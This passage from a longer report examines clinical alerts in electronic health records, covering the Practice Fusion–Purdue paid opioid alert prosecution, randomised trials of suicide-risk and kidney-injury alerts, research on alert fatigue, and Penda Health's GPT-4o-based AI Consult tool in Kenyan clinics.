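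The same presentation showed, awkwardly for Purdue, that only 39 percent of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment compared. This is weak evidence that the drugs worked badly, because doctors may have given them to the patients whose pain was hardest to treat. The comparison of prescribers has the same flaw.

Prosecutors believed that the alerts had a substantial effect. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), Practice Fusion would have to admit that the alerts "caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions" only if it broke the agreement and failed to remedy the breach. The claim rests on the higher prescribing rate among clinicians who got the alerts, so it adds no new evidence of causation.

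Even 100,000 extra prescriptions would be fewer than one for every 2,000 alerts. An effect that small per alert is plausible, and it could still have been very profitable. If the 2,777 patients in the sales projection had each received a monthly prescription for two years, that would have been about 67,000 prescriptions. Practice Fusion controlled who saw the alerts, so it could have measured their effect with a randomised trial. It could have logged the alerts without displaying them at a random half of its clinics, then compared prescriptions for patients who met the alert criteria in both halves.

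### Why the payment was a crime

The prosecutors' case was about the payment, so they did not need that measurement. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully solicit or receive payment in return for recommending, or arranging for, the purchase of something that a federal health programme may pay for. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, paid for some of Purdue's opioids, and Practice Fusion had asked for money to design an alert that would increase sales of those drugs. Under this theory, the deal would have been illegal even if the alert had been medically sound.

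Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including a criminal fine of about $25.4 million and a forfeiture of $959,700, the price of the contract. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, not all of which concerned opioids. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the civil claims also covered thirteen other paid-alert arrangements with drug companies and allegations that Practice Fusion had obtained government certification for its software by hiding missing features. The case was the first criminal action against a vendor of electronic health records.

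The civil claims suggest that the opioid alert was part of a wider business in sponsored alerts. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the government alleged that sponsors chose the guidelines behind alerts, set the conditions that triggered them and sometimes wrote the text, while doctors saw what looked like unbiased medical information. Practice Fusion's admissions covered only its deal with Purdue, not these broader allegations.

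The prosecution was also deferred. Prosecutors filed two felony charges but agreed to seek their dismissal after three years if Practice Fusion kept to the terms. The company had not come forward, so it received no credit for doing so. It had repeatedly told prosecutors that it had found nothing troubling, and they ended up conducting part of the investigation in secret. Practice Fusion removed its paid alerts only after prosecutors announced in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges.

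### Independent review of sponsored alerts

The agreement required an outside organisation to review and approve every sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) sets out the terms of this oversight, which was to last three years. Practice Fusion proposed candidate organisations and paid the costs, but prosecutors made the final choice. The chosen organisation had to hire medical experts with no financial connection to the sponsor to check that alerts were medically appropriate and "commercially neutral".

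Such a review would probably have stopped the pain alert, because a specialist comparing its menu with the CDC guideline would quickly have noticed that the menu offered extended-release opioids to people who had never taken an opioid. A subtler alert would be harder to catch. A sponsor could list only appropriate treatments and still gain sales through the conditions that trigger the alert, for example by prompting doctors to reconsider treatment when its own drug becomes an option. Experts reading the alert's text might find nothing wrong. They would also need to know how prescribing changed when the alert appeared, and the mandate did not require a trial.

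Outsiders could learn little from the reviews because the organisation reported to the company and to prosecutors, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company did have to publish the documents behind the original offence on a public website. The review requirement also covered only sponsored alerts at this one vendor. An unsponsored alert that the company designed to raise its own revenue would not have needed approval, and neither would a sponsored option in another company's AI assistant.

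### What happened to Purdue

Purdue pleaded guilty to three felonies in November 2020, including conspiring with Practice Fusion to violate the Anti-Kickback Statute. Purdue's chairman, Robert Miller, admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to increase sales of the company's extended-release opioids, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*. No drug company had previously been convicted of a crime over its dealings with a medical-record vendor.

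Purdue waited more than five years to be sentenced while its bankruptcy went through the courts. On 28 April 2026 a federal judge imposed a $3.544 billion fine and $2 billion in forfeiture, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. These sums are a poor measure of how seriously the court took the alert, because the other felonies involved payments to doctors and years of misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration. The government is expected to collect only $225 million, under a deal that left more money for settling thousands of other lawsuits, according to Mulvihill (2026) in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*. Prosecutors charged no individual employees or owners. Purdue was due to close on 1 May and hand its assets to a new company, Knoa Pharma, according to Fox Business' *Purdue Pharma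 sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case* (2026).

No second prosecution over a paid clinical alert seems to have followed. Law360's *Healthcare VP Gets 18 Months In $450M Medicare Scheme* describes a more recent fraud case, in which a former executive helped run a scheme that used medical software to create false prescriptions for orthotic braces. Practice Fusion's alerts instead influenced prescriptions that real doctors wrote for their own patients, which makes the wrongdoing much harder to see in any one prescription.

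### The emails and the screen

A doctor or pharmacist who examined the alerts closely could have found that they ignored medical guidelines, but a careless vendor with no sponsor could have made the same mistake. The evidence of motive came from inside the companies: the revenue projection, the emails about leaving that projection out of the proposal, the marketing staff's edits, and a May 2016 note in which a Practice Fusion employee observed that Purdue kept returning to "Rx lift", or more prescriptions, as the main goal.

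One of Purdue's lawyers, who attended the December 2016 meeting, was uneasy that the alert had not had a proper legal review and considered pausing it. Practice Fusion then sent material for a review, but the material did not explain the programme's commercial aim. The alert stayed in use for more than two years after that.

Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) presented the case as a warning about artificial intelligence, though the alerts followed simple fixed rules that people had written. A record company could now let a model vary the trigger conditions, menu entries and timing of its alerts, and keep whichever version does best on some target. If the target were a sponsor's sales, the motive would be clear, and the contract would show who paid. But the target might be the number of completed pain plans. The model could then learn to prompt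 doctors for pain scores more often and to offer treatments they readily choose, including extended-release opioids, even if no one had asked for more opioid prescriptions.

In that case there would be no sales projection and no email about concealing it. It would also be hard to show that anyone had knowingly taken money to promote a drug, which the Anti-Kickback Statute requires. Investigators would have to rely on the company's records of the target it set, the versions of the alert the model tried and the results of each, if it had kept them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020) required Practice Fusion to retain the versions of its code that it used for government testing and certification, which need not include every version of every alert. With complete records, though, investigators might learn more about the effect on patients than anyone learned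 from the Practice Fusion case. If the model had assigned versions to clinics at random, investigators could use its logs to work out how many extra prescriptions each version caused.

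## A pop-up against a side panel: suicide-risk alerts at Vanderbilt

A randomised trial could have shown how much Practice Fusion's pain alert changed prescribing. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ran such a trial on an alert that warns clinicians that a patient may be at risk of suicide. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the alert, a pop-up that interrupted the clinician and a note in a panel at the side of the screen.

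The trial took place in three neurology clinics, which treated movement disorders, neuromuscular disorders, and problems with behaviour and thinking. Some of these illnesses, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, but the clinics didn't screen every patient for it. Most people who die by suicide have seen a health professional in the previous year, often about something else, so a neurology appointment can be a chance to ask about suicide.

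### The same warning in two places

When a patient checked in, a statistical model used their diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details to estimate the probability that they would attempt suicide in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2 percent or higher, the record software chose either the pop-up or the side panel at random.

In the first version, a window opened over the record and an icon appeared in the side panel, where it stayed after the clinician dismissed the window. In the second, the panel showed the words "elevated suicide risk score", and a window identical to the pop-up opened only if the clinician moved the pointer over them. Because both versions gave the same prediction, wording and response options and differed only in layout, the trial comes close to isolating the effect of interrupting the clinician.

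Between August 2022 and February 2023, the clinics had 7,732 visits. The model flagged 596 of them (8 percent), involving 561 patients and 71 clinicians. The researchers got permission to skip individual consent, because asking for it might have prompted clinicians to ask about suicide.

### Decisions to screen and documented assessments

Clinicians decided to screen in 121 of the 289 visits with the pop-up (42 percent) and in 12 of the 307 with the side panel (4 percent). The rate was about 11 times as high with the pop-up, and the odds ratio was 17.7 (95 percent confidence interval, 6.4 to 48.8). Walsh and colleagues also describe this as an 18-fold higher rate, which overstates the difference because 18 is the ratio of the odds, or visits with a decision to screen divided by visits without one (121/168 for the pop-up and 12/295 for the side panel). The interval is wide because the side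 panel led to so few decisions to screen, but even its lower end is a large effect.

Clinicians recorded a decision to screen with a click, and two reviewers read the notes to see whether an assessment followed. They found a documented assessment after 63 of the 121 decisions in the pop-up group and 11 of the 12 in the side-panel group. Documented assessments therefore occurred in 22 percent of all visits with the pop-up and 4 percent with the panel, so the pop-up's advantage shrinks from elevenfold for decisions to about sixfold for assessments. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without writing down the answers. Others may have clicked the option to close the window, or meant to ask later and forgotten. The few who used the side panel had chosen to open it, which probably explains why nearly all of them followed through.

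The team also checked the same clinics' notes from a year earlier, before the alert existed, and found assessments in 64 of 832 visits (8 percent) by patients with similar predicted risk. Compared with that earlier rate, the rate was nearly three times as high with the pop-up and lower with the side panel.

The counts give reason to doubt the side panel's result. The 63 and 11 documented assessments all followed a recorded decision to screen. The previous year's rate would predict about 36 more in the other 463 visits. Either clinicians documented none in those visits, or the trial left their assessments out of its count. If it left them out, the figures for both versions are too low to compare with the previous year's. Comparing the two versions with each other is safer because the reviewers treated both alike.

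### No recorded attempts

The researchers searched Vanderbilt's records for the 30 days after the visits and found no suicide attempts, recorded suicidal thoughts, psychiatric admissions or related emergency visits in either group. Those records might not include patients who sought help elsewhere. The trial was also too small to detect a difference in such rare events, so it can't show that the pop-up prevented any.

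The model's average predicted risk for the flagged patients was between 3.3 and 3.4 percent, which would mean about 19 attempts among 561 people, but there were none. An earlier test had already shown that such predictions were too high. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran the model in shadow mode, logging its predictions without showing them to clinicians, for inpatients, emergency patients and people having day surgery. In settings that did not already screen everyone, 29 attempts followed 6,517 predictions of 2 percent or more, a rate of 1 in 225, or 0.4 percent. At that rate, one would expect two or three attempts among the trial's patients, and seeing none would not be surprising. The model could identify patients at higher risk than others, but its percentages greatly overstated their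 risk.

The results come from one medical centre, whose neurologists had helped to design the alert and knew about the trial. The same clinician could get both versions, and someone used to the pop-up may have assumed that no action was needed when it didn't appear. That would have made the side panel look less effective than it would be if used alone. There were also only about four pop-ups per clinician in six months, too few to show whether clinicians would tire of them.

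### How rare events produce false alarms

An alert for something rare will usually be wrong, even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 patients have a condition, and an alert catches 80 percent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves out 95 percent of the others (its specificity). The alert goes off for 80 of the 100 patients with the condition and for 495 of the 9,900 without it. Only 80 of the 575 alerts, or about 14 percent, are correct.

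In general, if p is the share of patients with the condition, the share of alerts that are true is

p × sensitivity ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

When p is small, the second term in the brackets dominates, so specificity matters most. Even if the alert caught all 100 cases, only 17 percent of alerts would be true (100 of 595). Raising the original alert's specificity from 95 to 99 percent would cut the false alarms to 99 and make 45 percent of alerts true. If only 1 patient in 1,000 had the condition, less than 2 percent of the original alerts would be true.

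Suicide attempts are about that rare. In the shadow test, in settings without universal screening, 58 attempts followed 65,398 predictions. The counts show what different thresholds would have meant:

| Alert threshold | Predictions flagged | Attempts among them (of 58) | Flagged predictions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 6,517 | 29 | 225 |
| 1 percent | 13,012 | 46 | 283 |
| 0.6 percent | 19,594 | 54 | 363 |

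The 2 percent threshold missed half of the attempts. Lowering it to 1 percent would have caught 17 more but doubled the number of alerts.

A prompt to ask a question can be worthwhile at a rate of false alarms that would be unacceptable in an alert to stop a treatment. The 2021 paper assumes that a screening conversation takes about a minute, and the conversation can reveal distress in someone who would never have attempted suicide. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 1 in 23 people flagged in the earlier testing later reported suicidal thoughts.

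### Why an override can be correct

Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports a pooled override rate of 79.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7), with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. Rates this high can occur without alert fatigue, although people often cite them as evidence of it. If only 14 percent of alerts are true, as in the example above, a clinician with perfect judgement would override 86 percent of them.

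A doctor may override a drug-interaction alert because the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble, or because a blood test is already arranged. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study of American primary care, examined 496 overridden interaction alerts from the 62 clinicians who overrode them most. Reviewers judged 68 percent of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29 to 100 percent. Two hospitals with the same override rate could have very different numbers of inappropriate overrides.

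An alert can also affect care even when a doctor overrides it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may dismiss a warning while prescribing, which the software counts as an override, and then stop one of the drugs or order a heart tracing. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, some of whom found alerts useful even though they dismissed them quickly. Accepting an alert doesn't prove that anyone acted on it, since the 121 decisions at Vanderbilt were followed by only 63 documented assessments.

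Researchers have rarely said what would count as alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with an operational definition, meaning a rule for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts, which is a possible cause of fatigue rather than fatigue itself. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

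Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other influences such as workload. This is a better measure because correctly dismissing a false alarm counts as an appropriate response. However, nobody has validated it yet, and it takes more work because someone has to judge each response against the patient's record. It could also miss fatigue that set in before measurement began. If a hospital takes its baseline after ten years of pop-ups, the rate of appropriate responses may stay stable because it is already low.

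### Overload and repetition

Alert fatigue has two common explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians get so many alerts, many of them uninformative, that they can't pick out the useful ones while doing complicated work. The other is desensitisation, in which a particular alert loses its effect as people get used to it. A hospital facing overload should remove low-value alerts, while one facing desensitisation might retire old alerts or change how they look.

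In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The clinicians worked at the Institute for Family Health, the network of clinics that later took part in the study of 12-tablet presets. Each year, the median clinician got more than 4,000 reminders about matters such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and almost 1,000 drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts repeated one the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

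Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10 percent lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. The pattern was less clear for drug alerts, partly because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them, which left little room for a decline.

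To test for desensitisation, the team followed six newly introduced reminders. Only the flu vaccination reminder had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall, probably because later patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

These results support the overload explanation, but they are weak evidence against desensitisation. Six reminders are few, and the clinicians had already seen thousands of others in the same format. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Several of the Australian doctors also said they had grown used to alerts, and one said that colour and typeface stop mattering once the same box has appeared 20 times in a day.

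When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88 percent of its repeats for that patient, compared with 52 percent when they had accepted the first one. They may have stopped reading the reminders, or they may have remembered a sound decision and made it again. Either way, the repeats did little good, so removing them is a sensible first step. However, the study was observational, and clinicians who get many reminders per visit may differ in other ways, such as having sicker patients than the records show.

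### Kidney-injury alerts at six hospitals

Alert fatigue builds up over many alerts, but a single alert may also do harm directly, and a large trial found a possible case. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that affects about 15 percent of hospital patients and often goes unnoticed, so many hospitals have introduced alerts for it. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. For half of them, a pop-up appeared when any clinician who could write orders opened the record. For the others, the software logged the alert without showing it. The pop-up returned each time a clinician opened the record until that clinician agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, which silenced it for 48 hours. The alerts reached a median of seven clinicians per patient.

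The alert made no difference to the main outcome. Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of patients in the alert group and 20.9 percent in the other group had died, needed dialysis or had their kidney injury worsen (relative risk 1.02, 95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Clinicians did notice the alert. They ordered intravenous drips for 38 percent of patients in the alert group, compared with 35 percent in the other group, and recorded the diagnosis for 70 percent, compared with 63 percent.

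At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 percent of patients in the alert group died (59 people), compared with 8.6 percent in the comparison group (33 people). The adjusted relative risk was 1.58, with a confidence interval of 1.08 to 2.31. In records from two years before the trial, the death rate at these hospitals was also 8.6 percent, so the comparison group's rate was not unusually low.

The researchers accounted for extra fluids, which can overload the heart and lungs, but this did not reduce the association. Neither did accounting for the kind of clinician who got the alert, the drugs patients received afterwards, or the number of other alerts. "We don't have one clear culprit", Wilson said in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021). The remaining explanations are harder to measure. The pop-up may have distracted clinicians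 from more important care, or led them to do something unnecessary for fear of being sued. Teaching hospitals may also have had safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that caught the resulting mistakes.

Chance is still a plausible explanation for the extra deaths at two of the hospitals. Wilson and colleagues consider it unlikely because the p-value for the difference in deaths was 0.003. But although they had planned to compare individual hospitals, they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Across all six hospitals, 8.9 percent of patients died in each arm of the trial, so the excess at two hospitals was offset by fewer deaths at the other four. Dividing up data with no overall difference can easily produce such a pattern. The finding doesn't prove that these alerts kill people, but it is a good reason to test them more carefully.

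The trial could also have missed harm to other patients, for example if a pop-up about one patient made a doctor forget something about the next. The same clinicians treated both groups, so the next patient could have been in either one, and the harm would have largely cancelled out of the comparison. Detecting it would require randomising whole wards or hospitals.

Later evidence on kidney alerts is mixed. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, though alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury and more dialysis. As with opioid presets, results differed by type of study. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024) reports that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies found better patient outcomes, while the three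 randomised trials were less favourable.

Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, pooled eight studies and found that the alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions. The Vanderbilt pop-up has likewise been shown to change what clinicians do, but not to reduce harm to patients.

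### Competing for the same attention

The Vanderbilt pop-up seems to take little of clinicians' time when considered alone. It raised the share of visits with a documented assessment by 18 percentage points, or one more assessment for every five or six pop-ups. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, a 2026 study of a pop-up about antibiotics for sinusitis, found that clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge each alert. At that speed, clinicians would spend about 40 seconds dismissing pop-ups for each additional assessment, plus the time for the conversation.

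It takes more pop-ups to reach people who would otherwise attempt suicide. If 1 in 225 flagged patients will attempt suicide within 30 days, and the pop-up adds an assessment for 18 in 100 of them, it takes about 1,200 pop-ups to add one assessment of such a patient. That is roughly a year of flagged visits at the three clinics, and the assessment might not prevent the attempt. Still, acknowledging 1,200 pop-ups would take less than two and a half hours, which many people would consider worthwhile.

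But the time an interruption takes is a poor measure of its harm. One of the Australian doctors described having six pieces of information in mind when an alert appeared, and forgetting two of them. Those two might concern a drug dose or another patient, and no log would connect a resulting mistake to the pop-up. Stronger interruptions can do more obvious harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, describes an alert that made it very hard to order the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. The alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

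The people responsible for kidney care, vaccination and drug safety can each make a similar case for their own pop-up, but all the pop-ups compete for the same clinician's attention. If each additional reminder in a visit lowers the acceptance of every reminder by 30 percent, as figures from Ancker's team suggest, two reminders would lead to 1.4 times as many acceptances as one, and three would lead to 1.47 times as many. A fourth would bring the total down to 1.37 times, so clinicians would act on fewer reminders than with three. The exact turning point is unreliable because the 30 percent comes from differences between clinicians, not from an experiment. But the calculation shows how an alert can increase the action it was designed to prompt while reducing the total number of useful things that get done.

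Hospitals may not notice this, because the people who approve alerts often judge them differently from the people who receive them. In a 2026 interview study, *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety incidents, while clinicians wanted it to change treatment and help patients. The study recommends matching the degree of interruption to how critical the matter is and what else the clinician is doing at the time.

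A designer who follows that advice has to rank the suicide alert against every other alert in the clinic, including other departments' alerts. A language model can assign the severity levels, as one now does in Kenya, and a hospital can cap the total number of alerts, but either way some true warnings will end up in the side panel. At Vanderbilt, clinicians decided to screen patients after only 4 percent of the warnings shown in the side panel.

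## A language model that decides when to interrupt: AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model during the visit. For every patient, the model's answer determines whether the clinician gets a warning and whether the warning interrupts their work. At Vanderbilt, by contrast, people chose the predicted risk at which an alert would appear, and the software picked between a pop-up and a side panel at random.

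Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, spend another year as supervised interns and then treat patients of all ages on their own. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

### From a finished field to a coloured signal

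*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Consult works. The clinician fills in fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. When the clinician finishes typing in a field and leaves it, the record software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, with a prompt written for that stage of the visit. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

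Green means no concerns, and the screen shows a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and rings an on-screen bell, which the clinician can click or ignore. Red means a critical concern and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can do so without changing anything. If the clinician changes the entry, the software calls the model again, and the colour may change.

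In one visit, a clinician saw a vomiting two-year-old whose blood test showed anaemia, but entered only tonsillitis as the diagnosis. A red pop-up flagged the anaemia and suggested looking for a cause, such as a lack of iron. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. Penda's prompt for this stage includes almost the same case as an example, in which the alert should stay red until the clinician addresses the missing anaemia diagnosis.

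### The version that waited for a request

In the first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button and choose the kind of feedback they wanted. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits over eight months, but that clinicians might skip the tool when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness, because a case can look familiar because the clinician has missed something. The paper calls the problem "overconfidence-related underutilisation" and recommends considering designs that don't depend on clinicians asking for feedback.

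The evidence on the safety of this version is mixed. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 of its responses, was able to rate 99, and found none harmful. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 responses and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8 percent). At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 responses would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards. The panel considered only 37 of its 115 cases a major concern. If Penda's team would have counted only cases that serious, its chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 12.

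At least some of the harmful advice appeared in the clinician's final notes in 67 of the 115 cases. Across all visits, however, clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool 62 percent of the time. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice. Still, an automatic version would show clinicians more advice, both good and bad, and these figures give little reason to assume that they would reliably act on only the good advice.

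### When to call the model

Penda relaunched the tool in January 2025 to run in the background of every visit. The designers first considered calling the model only when the clinician sent the patient to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the notes are fairly complete, so the model has more information. But the clinician has often already explained the plan to the patient, and changing it is awkward. The tool instead calls the model whenever the clinician leaves a field in the patient's record, so the advice arrives while the plan is still easy to change.

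The new trigger caused its own problem in testing. If a red pop-up about the vital signs appeared while a clinician was halfway through the clinical notes, acknowledging it counted as leaving the notes field, so the software sent the unfinished notes to the model. The response could be another red pop-up, this time about missing notes, and acknowledging that one would trigger another call to the model. Engineers stopped the loop by no longer counting an acknowledgement as leaving a field.

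Speed mattered for the same reason as the trigger, because a late warning arrives after the clinician has decided. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better on hard medical questions, but Penda found that quick feedback mattered more. Even GPT-4o became too slow once many clinicians used the tool at once, so Penda rewrote the software to respond in less than three seconds on average.

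The green tick also let clinicians move on sooner. An early design displayed nothing when the model found no problem, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

### Thresholds written as examples

Penda controls how often each colour appears mainly by rewording the prompts, which describe the three colours and illustrate them with short cases. In one red example, a four-year-old has a cough and difficulty breathing, but nobody has recorded a breathing rate.

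The first prompts produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The requests were reasonable, but clinicians would have had to document far more than they were used to in order to meet them all. Penda made the prompt more lenient, and it now rules out a red alert for a missing sexual history in someone with a mild sore throat. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool also flagged children's missing blood pressure readings, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

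A threshold of this kind is easy to change, but the effect of a change is hard to predict. The Vanderbilt team could count in its logs how many more alerts a threshold of 1 percent would produce than one of 2 percent. Nobody can tell from a sentence about sore throats how many alerts it will remove, so Penda has to run the new wording on real or past visits and count how often each colour appears. The design also makes it easy to replace the model, and Penda would have to repeat this test if it did, because another model may separate "moderate" from "critical" cases differently, even with the same wording.

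### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool logged the colours without displaying them. The study covered 39,849 visits according to its abstract, but the two groups' totals add up to 39,579. OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

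From March onwards, after an initial month, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18) than those without it. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. They also made 32 percent fewer errors in taking patients' histories.

Physicians found these errors in written records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. But the physicians also found fewer inappropriate medications in that group, which is harder to explain by note length alone. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Random disagreement usually makes a difference between groups look smaller, so it is not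 a good reason to dismiss the result.

When two OpenAI models rated the notes in place of physicians, treatment errors appeared to fall by 19 to 22 percent. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The clinicians had spent weeks revising their notes to meet one OpenAI model's criteria, so other OpenAI models might well rate those notes more favorably than physicians did.

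OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. It sells the model, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and advised on the tool's further development. Several of the paper's authors worked there, and most of the others worked at Penda.

The study found no clear benefit to patients. About eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those treated with the tool and 4.3 percent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The follow-up calls also showed that patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure of quality. Among patients who had received inappropriate medication, 7.9 percent sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those whose medication was all appropriate, perhaps because the first group had come expecting a drug and got one.

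### Visits "left in red"

Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate most closely. This is the share of visits in which the model's last response for at least one part of the record was red. The rate in shadow mode, when clinicians saw no alerts, served as the baseline.

In the first month the rate was 35 to 40 percent in both groups. Clinicians who saw the pop-ups had to acknowledge them, but that took only a click, and they left about as many problems in the record as colleagues who saw none. The reasons included slow responses and red alerts that did not always appear on the screen. Some clinicians also wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and others, according to OpenAI, did not realise that red alerts were important.

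Penda then began what it called active deployment. Experienced colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers presented cases in which acting on a red alert had improved care. Clinicians with the tool also received their own left-in-red rates and were told which tenth of their peers they fell in. The rate for clinicians with the tool fell to 20 percent, while the rate in shadow mode stayed near 40 percent. The tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates reached zero. Those with the highest rates got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had lost interest.

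The reduction in treatment errors was also larger in this period, at 13 percent compared with 4 percent in the first month. This could be due to the coaching and rankings or to the software repairs Penda had made by then, and the results can't separate these effects because Penda coached everyone who had the tool. An experiment could separate them by giving all the clinicians the working software and only half of them the rankings.

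Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with an initial red response, before the clinician could react to it, fell from 45 to 35 percent, while in shadow mode it stayed between 45 and 50 percent. The clinicians with the tool had clearly learned to anticipate the model. They may have become better at medicine, at writing what the model looks for, or probably both. Switching the tool off for some of them and having physicians examine how they treat patients would help distinguish these explanations.

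In shadow mode, the software also logged warnings that nobody saw. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after a visit that triggered several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen levels died. The model had returned red alerts recommending oxygen, but this was early in the rollout, and Penda couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen them. Penda's reviewers thought acting on the alerts might have prevented both deaths.

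### The randomised trial

A trial designed to measure the effect on patients began four days after the rollout study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

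The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing whether the officer had used the tool. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

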